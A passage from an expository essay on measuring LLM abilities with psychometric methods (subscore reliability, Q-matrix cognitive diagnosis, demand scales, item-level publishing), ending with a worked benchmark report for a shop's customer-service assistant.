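The result also depends on which models are compared. If the shop considers only models whose true data-protection accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of the 200-item score falls from 0.93 to 0.33. A subscore that separates thousands of models of varying ability may therefore help little in choosing among the best five.

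Builders can estimate in advance whether a planned part is likely to pass. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer this formula, where q is the part's correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for noise:

value = 1.15 + 0.51r − 0.67q

A value above 1 means the subscore is worth reporting. Feinberg and Wainer state that the formula and Haberman's test agree on twelve subscores from two medical and public health exams. Without rounding, however, two borderline subscores pass Haberman's test and narrowly fail the formula. The formula is a reasonable planning aid, but it comes from simulations of human exams.

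Haberman's test treats r, R and ρ as known, although they are estimates, as *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) also points out. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) adds significance tests, which matter more for a benchmark with 30 models than for an exam with thousands of candidates.

If a subscore fails, the builder can write more items for that part or merge it with a similar one. The builder can also estimate the true subscore from the subscore and the total together. This gives the future teacher 14.4 in mathematics, and on that exam the combined estimate was more accurate in all four subjects than an estimate from either score alone. Xie and colleagues use a related method for 56 MMLU subjects, half of which have 173 items or fewer, estimating all the subject abilities together. The drawback is that a chemistry score then depends partly on answers about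 law, so a model trained mainly on law could get too much credit for chemistry.

### Profiles from a table of skills

Items grouped by topic can still test different skills. Cognitive diagnosis therefore starts from a table, called a Q-matrix, with a row for each item and a column for each skill. A 1 means the item requires the skill. The method combines this table with the response matrix to estimate which skills each model has mastered.

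In a common version, a model answers an item correctly with probability c if it has mastered every skill the item requires, and with a lower probability g if it lacks any of them. On an item that requires both algebra and geometry, a model that has mastered only algebra therefore does no better than one that has mastered neither.

*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) applies this version to the hardest level of MATH. A program converted each question and its solution into a list of numbers representing their meaning, then grouped similar items into 28 clusters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro summarized the skill behind each cluster. The resulting table listed one skill per item, and the researchers revised it using the models' answers. For example, a problem about the shortest distance to a curve was first listed under "range of functions",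 and the revision added "solve equations".

The original data had 4,491 models and 1,324 items. Liu and colleagues removed every model and item with fewer than 5% correct answers, which left 2,765 models and 903 items. The resulting profiles therefore don't cover the hardest third of the items. DeepSeek's models had an average mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations.

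The word "mastery" is too strong here. The paper doesn't make clear whether its reported average of 0.53 is the chance that a model with all the skills an item requires gets it right or the chance that it gets it wrong. Either way, a model that has supposedly mastered those skills succeeds only about half the time. Models' average mastery also had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their plain accuracy, so any new information has to be in the differences between skills.

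Liu and colleagues checked the method on simulated data but didn't test whether the real profiles predict answers to new items. In a simulation with 30 skills, 1,000 items and 3,000 models, with c at 0.7 and g at 0.3, the method classified 98% of individual skills correctly but got all 30 right for at most 61% of the models. With 2,000 items, it got all 30 right for 94% of the models. The simulated answers followed the method's own equation, so real profiles are probably less accurate.

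In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether estimates of a model's abilities could predict its answers to new items. They defined 35 mathematical abilities, including areas of knowledge such as algebra and processes such as multi-step problem solving, and estimated them for 41 models on MATH-500 and the mathematics items of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They held out a random tenth of each benchmark's items and predicted the answers to those items using abilities estimated from the rest. They also used abilities estimated from one benchmark to predict answers on another.

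They measured success by AUC, the probability that the method predicts a higher chance of a correct answer on an item the model gets right than on one the model gets wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The method's AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 within benchmarks and 0.77 to 0.86 between them.

The paper's baselines make these figures look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues compare them with plain accuracy and one-ability IRT, which both score exactly 0.5 because they give every unseen item the same chance of success and so can't rank the items. A fairer baseline would predict each model's answers from the average profile of all 41 models. If it did almost as well, the labels would mainly be identifying items that are hard for all the models, and a model's own profile would add little.

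The same problem affects the evidence that the abilities are stable. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in all three benchmarks, 14 had rank correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. Differences between models in general mathematical ability would produce such correlations even if the 19 abilities were really one. Abilities with fewer than ten items gave unreliable results, as one would expect from Haberman's test.

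### Rating items on general scales of demand

A skills table records only whether an item needs a skill, whereas *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025) rates how much of each ability an item demands. It uses 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. For example, a puzzle about what someone falsely believes may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

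As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve an item at level 2, and one in 100 can solve an item at level 3. Zhou and colleagues based these estimates on education statistics and haven't yet calibrated the scales by testing people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has an even chance of success. This level is found by plotting the model's success against level for the items on which no other demand is rated higher than the one the scale measures. This requires only that model's answers, so adding a hundred weak models to the study wouldn't change the result, whereas in IRT it would.

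The ratings can explain scores that otherwise seem inconsistent. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder part of OlymMATH, though all four supposedly test reasoning. Its quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item is rated 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while hard OlymMATH items are rated about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA items require less reasoning than even the easier OlymMATH items but much more scientific knowledge.

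Zhou and colleagues then tested predictions for 15 models on 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. For each model, a program learned to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The average AUC was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to predict success from the question text, a much stronger comparison than a method that can't order the items at all, did about equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, at 0.79.

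However, the items were unusually clean. Zhou and colleagues removed about 16% of the original battery for suspected faults, and later about 12% of the remaining items because two AI graders didn't clearly agree on an answer. A user's real questions won't be filtered this way. The battery also has few good items at level 5 or above, and the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, already got 84% right. Profiles of the best models of late 2026 would mean little without harder items. Other researchers can extend the scales, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already uses them to study models' propensities.

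### Who assigns the labels, and who can read the profile

Language models did most of the labelling in all three projects. Experts reviewed Zhang and colleagues' full list of abilities but checked only a random 10% of the item labels. GPT-4o made all 289,944 ratings for the demand scales.

Five co-authors of the paper rated a sample of 900 cases, with three raters per case. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on the r_WG index, which is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as ratings chosen uniformly at random from the six levels. An index of 0.83 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels, or a factor of about five in rarity, since each level is meant to be ten times rarer among people than the one below.

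GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters' consensus after discussion averaged 0.86. This is good enough for comparing whole benchmarks, but a single item's rating could easily be off by a level. The raters had worked on the project, and outsiders with only the written instructions might agree less.

A long list of skill scores may be no easier to read than a total. Suppose two models are equally good at each of 28 skills, and each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If the errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that the models will seem to differ on at least one skill. Readers who don't know this will probably notice that skill first.

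Experts can also name more skills than the data support. Sinharay and colleagues describe a computer literacy test for which a committee identified seven areas of performance. The answers showed only one factor, so test takers get only an overall score. Sinharay and colleagues also noted in 2011 that even specialists in cognitive diagnosis acknowledged that no one had made a convincing case for its extra complexity.

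Profiles are most useful to developers who want to know why a model fails, as in the OlymMATH example. Developers can write more items to follow up an apparent weakness. Someone choosing between models is usually helped more by scores on three to six parts that each have enough items and match something they need. The finer profile can go in an appendix.

### Publishing the answers to single items

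If publishers release results for each item, readers can group the items into their own parts, so publishers don't have to guess which parts every reader needs. Readers can also choose their own weights and calculate the overlap between two models' errors, which Longjohn and colleagues couldn't calculate for VTAB. According to Land and Bikel, Every Eval Ever, a 2026 repository from Batzner and colleagues, accepts results for single items as well as for whole benchmarks.

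Item results also make errors easier to find. Maintainers could repeat Land and Bikel's search for wrong keys whenever new models arrive.

The risk is that test questions leak into training data. If 20% of a benchmark's questions leak and a model that would otherwise score 70% gets all of those right, its score rises to 76% even though its ability hasn't improved. MMLU's questions are already public, so publishing whether a model got each one right or wrong adds little risk. With a private test, the danger comes mainly from releasing the questions or models' written answers, which often repeat the question.

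Maintainers of a private test can publish the ones and zeros with item numbers and part labels but without the text of the questions. Outsiders could then calculate subscores and standard errors and flag suspicious items. They couldn't read a flagged item to see whether its key is wrong, so the maintainers would need to let a few independent reviewers see the questions. The maintainers could also publish a sample of items and stop counting them in the score.

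### A worked report

A report on how two models did on the online shop's suite could start with the purpose, which is to choose an assistant that answers customers' written messages in English. The shop set the weights before testing any model, based on its view that billing errors and leaks of personal data are about equally costly.

| Part | Items | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
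| Products, orders and returns | 500 | 40% | 90 ± 3 | 92 ± 2 |
| Billing problems with several steps | 300 | 30% | 70 ± 5 | 84 ± 4 |
| Refusing to reveal another customer's data | 200 | 30% | 95 ± 3 | 78 ± 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 85.5 ± 2.1 | 85.4 ± 2.4 |

Return rules are not reported separately because they failed Haberman's test. The ranges are two standard errors and apply to new items of the same kinds, assuming independent items. The models differ clearly on billing and data protection but not on products, orders and returns. Their order in the total depends on the weights, since moving one percentage point of weight from data protection to billing would put B ahead by 0.2 points.

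Reviewers checked 100 random items, found two wrong answer keys and corrected them. If the other 900 items are similar, about 18 more keys are wrong, which could explain the two-point gap in the first part. All the requests for personal data are direct, so the suite doesn't test whether a customer could trick the assistant into revealing it. The shop publishes the result for every item but keeps the questions private.

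The scores don't support claims about other languages, about return rules on their own or about intelligence in general. They also can't show whether a model refuses too often, because the data-protection part contains no harmless requests that look suspicious. They don't show that A is safe to use either, since it revealed personal data in 10 of 200 cases. A shop that can't accept such leaks should reject both models, regardless of their total scores.
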